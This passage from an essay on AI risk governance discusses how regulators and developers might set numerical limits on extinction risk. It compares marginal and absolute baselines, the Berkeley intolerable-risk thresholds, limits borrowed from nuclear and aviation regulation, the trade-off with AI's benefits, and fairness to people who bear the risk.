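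Stelling and colleagues found that no company documented how it had set its risk tolerance, and almost none mentioned seeking outside guidance. They suggest that analysing AI risk may require methods that don't exist yet, whereas companies can copy good governance from other industries. The lack of methods explains why a company might be unable to say whether it meets a limit, but not why no company has given a number for the limit it would want to meet, since that is a question about values and needs no measurement.

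### When the baseline moves

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) criticise capability thresholds for showing mainly that harm is possible. The thresholds often leave out the people who might want to cause harm and the defences that might stop them, so a developer has trouble justifying any particular safeguard.

Developers also consider marginal risk, the difference that a model makes compared with some baseline. They have used human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model and their competitors' models as baselines. European transport regulators similarly require a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. This works fairly well when the existing system is a railway with a long accident record. In AI, the baseline may be a model released a few months ago, and the total risk can rise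 without any single release appearing to matter.

Suppose that a developer's first model carries a 1 in a million chance of extinction each year and that each new model may at most double the previous model's risk. The seventh model after the first could then carry a risk of 1 in 7,800 a year, above HSE's limit for the public. If the rule instead let each model add 1 in a million, an absolute increase like the percentage points in Koessler and colleagues' example, the same seven releases would raise the risk to only 8 in a million. Neither rule sets a ceiling on the risk, but it would grow far more slowly under the second.

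Comparison with competitors can make a developer's own risk look smaller. In the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, Anthropic wrote that if another developer had already released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards", because its own addition to the risk would be small. The added risk of extinction does shrink as the competitor's system gets more dangerous. If a rival's system has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone and a developer's own system independently has a 10 per cent chance, the second system raises the total only from 50 to 55 per cent, because in half of cases the rival's system would kill everyone anyway. The developer could therefore justify a 10 per cent risk as a 5 per cent one by citing a more dangerous competitor.

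Marginal risk is still useful to a developer deciding whether to release a model, because it measures what difference the release would make. If the developer holds back and a more careless company takes its place, the world may be in greater danger. But a regulator with authority over both companies doesn't have to accept the rival's risk as given. It can cap the total risk, which a limit on marginal risk does not do.

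### The Berkeley recommendations

Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, went further than most by recommending specific thresholds for intolerable risk. A model crosses the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it is substantially more useful to a malicious user than sources such as scientific papers and technical manuals. For cyberattacks, one sign of intolerable risk is that a model changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can respond.

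They wanted these thresholds to include a margin of safety. A developer should act when the increase in risk is "substantial", before it becomes "severe". If it plans to publish a model's weights, so that anyone can run and modify it, the developer might set the limit halfway to the ability of a human expert. For some thresholds, it should disregard the model's safeguards, since users can often get round them or remove them through further training.

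The margin depends partly on how a regulator treats uncertainty. Raman and colleagues describe two tests, one that compares the average estimate with the threshold and another that uses the upper end of the range. Suppose a developer's best estimate of its yearly extinction risk is 1 in 10 million, with a range from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 1,000, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The best estimate passes easily, but the upper end exceeds the limit by a factor of ten. The average could pass or fail, depending on how much weight the top of the range gets, so it may give a different result from the best estimate. When a range overlaps the threshold, Raman and colleagues would have the developer collect a larger sample. That is good advice for a study of how much a model helps novices in a laboratory, but it doesn't work for extinction, which can't be observed repeatedly.

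They write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could justify giving up reasonable efforts to avoid them. Regulators may weigh benefits against risks only before the risks become intolerable. HSE treats its intolerable band similarly.

Raman and colleagues don't specify how probable an outcome must be before its risk is intolerable. They accept that probability matters, since they say it might be tolerable for a novice to learn about such weapons if the chance of building one was close to zero. They also say that likelihood estimates should ideally supplement their thresholds. But their examples use letters in place of numbers, such as a z per cent increase in the likelihood of losing control, and they state that they don't draw red lines. They chose conservative capability thresholds because they lacked reliable likelihood estimates. A developer could stay within every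 threshold without knowing whether its chance of causing extinction was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a trillion.

They did not want industry alone to choose the values for the letters. In a survey they cite, between 51 and 78 per cent of experts thought third parties should set such thresholds, and almost 97 per cent thought it technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model crossed one. They also note that governments might disagree about what is intolerable, because damage a rich country could afford to repair might be a catastrophe in a poorer one. That reason mostly doesn't apply to extinction, since no country could recover from it, however rich.

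### Borrowing numbers from other industries

Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, collected numerical limits from engineering, medicine and other fields to show how cautious they are compared with attitudes to AI. The figures for grandstands and rocket launches given earlier come from the same comparison, also titled *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*. The last column here shows what each probability would mean if someone copied it straight across to extinction:

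| Failure | Limit or target | Expected deaths if the accident were extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Damage to a reactor core, United States | 1 in 10,000 a year | 800,000 a year |
| Failure of the brakes on all of a car's wheels | 1 in 100 million an hour | 700,000 a year of continuous driving |
| Catastrophic failure of an aircraft, United States | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 70,000 a year of continuous flying |
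| Large release from a reactor, United States | 1 in 100,000 a year | 80,000 a year |
| Large release from a reactor, France | 1 in 10 million a year | 800 a year |
| Most severe structural failure of a hospital, United States | 1 in 10 million a year | 800 a year |

Over a year of continuous flying (8,760 hours), the aircraft limit is more lenient than the French figure for a large release, even though the hourly limits look much stricter than the yearly ones.

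Copying the probability also ignores the number of people at risk. If an aircraft carries 200 people, its limit permits about 0.0018 expected deaths a year. An extinction risk of 1 in 4.6 trillion a year would give the same number of expected deaths, and is nearly six times stricter than R2P2's extended line. But the limit applies to each aircraft separately. If 10,000 such aircraft were in the air at any time, they could cause 17.5 expected deaths a year, equivalent to an annual extinction risk of about 1 in 460 million. The limit for an AI system is therefore 10,000 times looser if the system is compared to the whole fleet rather than to one aircraft.

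The computer scientist Stuart Russell has drawn an analogy with nuclear plants, and reactor targets can also supply a limit for extinction if expected deaths are held constant. If a large release would kill 1,000 people, the American target permits 0.01 expected deaths a year. The limit for extinction is then 1 in 800 billion a year, the same as R2P2's with a slope of 1. The French target gives 1 in 80 trillion. The exact match with R2P2 is a coincidence of assuming 1,000 deaths; with 100 deaths, both reactor-based limits would be ten times stricter. Even so, the American and R2P2 limits are fairly close to each other, although the regulators started from quite different hazards, and both are far from the figures in the table.

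Zamalloa-Chion proposed no number for AI, and did not want regulators to ask for "fake low probabilities" that a laboratory could support with clever experiments. Zamalloa-Chion concluded that caution matters more than precise estimates, that developers should keep the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), and that anyone gambling with every life on Earth should accept a much smaller risk than for the collapse of a skyscraper. The comparison supports the last point well, but it gives less support to ALARP because ALARP sets no ceiling on the remaining risk.

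Max Tegmark and colleagues have proposed that companies calculate a "Compton constant", an estimate of the risk. This could be compared with a limit, but someone would still have to choose that limit.

### What a strict limit could cost

CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* examines the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries and finds that government agencies commonly set acceptable levels of risk by weighing a technology's benefits against its possible harm. Aviation regulators, for example, accept some risk of crashes because people want to travel. If AI could cure diseases, refusing or delaying it would also let people die, so a limit set without regard to benefits might be too strict.

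The objection is strong against the extended lines. Suppose an AI system would prevent a million deaths from disease every year but had a 1 in a billion yearly chance of causing extinction. Counting only people now alive, that risk amounts to eight expected deaths a year, yet it is 800 times the limit set by R2P2's slope-1 line. On the same count, expected deaths would equal lives saved when the yearly risk reached 1 in 8,000.

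Counting the 10¹⁶ future people assumed earlier lowers the break-even point to 1 in 10 billion a year. That is still 80 times R2P2's limit when only living people are counted, so even someone who cares a great deal about the future might find the extended line too strict for a technology this useful. An advocate of AI could add that the technology may protect against other dangers, such as natural pandemics, in which case the regulator should look at the net change in extinction risk. Zamalloa-Chion replies that humanity faces no looming threat for which superintelligence is the only hope.

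A developer could also delay a system instead of never releasing it. If it spends an extra year on safety and then releases the same system, people lose one year's benefits, or a million lives in this example. The delay is worth it if it lowers the total chance of extinction by more than 1 in 8,000. Nobody can measure an improvement that small, but estimates of the total risk from AI are often well above 1 in 100. If the risk is 1 in 100, the year's work would only have to remove about an eightieth of it.

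All of this assumes the benefits are known. Ziosi and colleagues point out that cost-benefit analysis is poorly suited to safety-critical decisions when uncertainty is high, and to public goods and harms that are hard to measure. They mention robust decision-making, a method from climate planning that tests each option against many possible futures. On average, releasing the system in the example would save 200,000 more people than it killed if the yearly risk were 1 in 10,000, but would kill 79 million more than it saved if the risk were 1 in 100. A planner who couldn't tell which risk was right would probably look for an option that did reasonably well in both cases, such as a narrower system that could find cures and do little else. Ziosi and colleagues warn that such methods are largely untested for frontier AI.

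### What people are owed

A developer might not be entitled to impose the risk even if its AI would save more people than it killed. People who never agreed to a danger can reasonably ask for a limit on it, however much others gain. HSE's equity criterion is based on this idea.

Everybody would face the same risk of extinction, but the benefits would be unequal, so some people would still bear the risk on others' behalf. Suppose the system with a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk saves a million people each year, mostly old people who gain ten years of life apiece. About 60 million people die each year, so a newborn child has roughly a 1 in 60 chance of eventually being saved, which is worth about two months of life on average. Over 80 years, she also faces a 0.8 per cent chance of dying in an extinction, which would take about 40 years from her on average, so her expected loss is nearly four months.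 The system would leave her worse off even though it saves lives in total, and she is too young to be asked whether she accepts the risk.

An advocate of the technology can answer that a ceiling on risk also harms patients, who die of diseases that the system would have cured. HSE's rules treat these patients differently from the people the system endangers, because the developer creates the danger to those people but only fails to remove the danger to patients. Many people share that intuition.

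The right to a limit on risk doesn't settle how low that limit should be. Fairness to each person supports a limit on individual risk, which HSE's figures would put at 1 in 10,000 a year, or 1 in 100,000 if regulators treated AI like a new nuclear station. To justify a limit as low as 1 in 800 billion, a regulator has to argue from the total number of deaths, and must then count the patients too.
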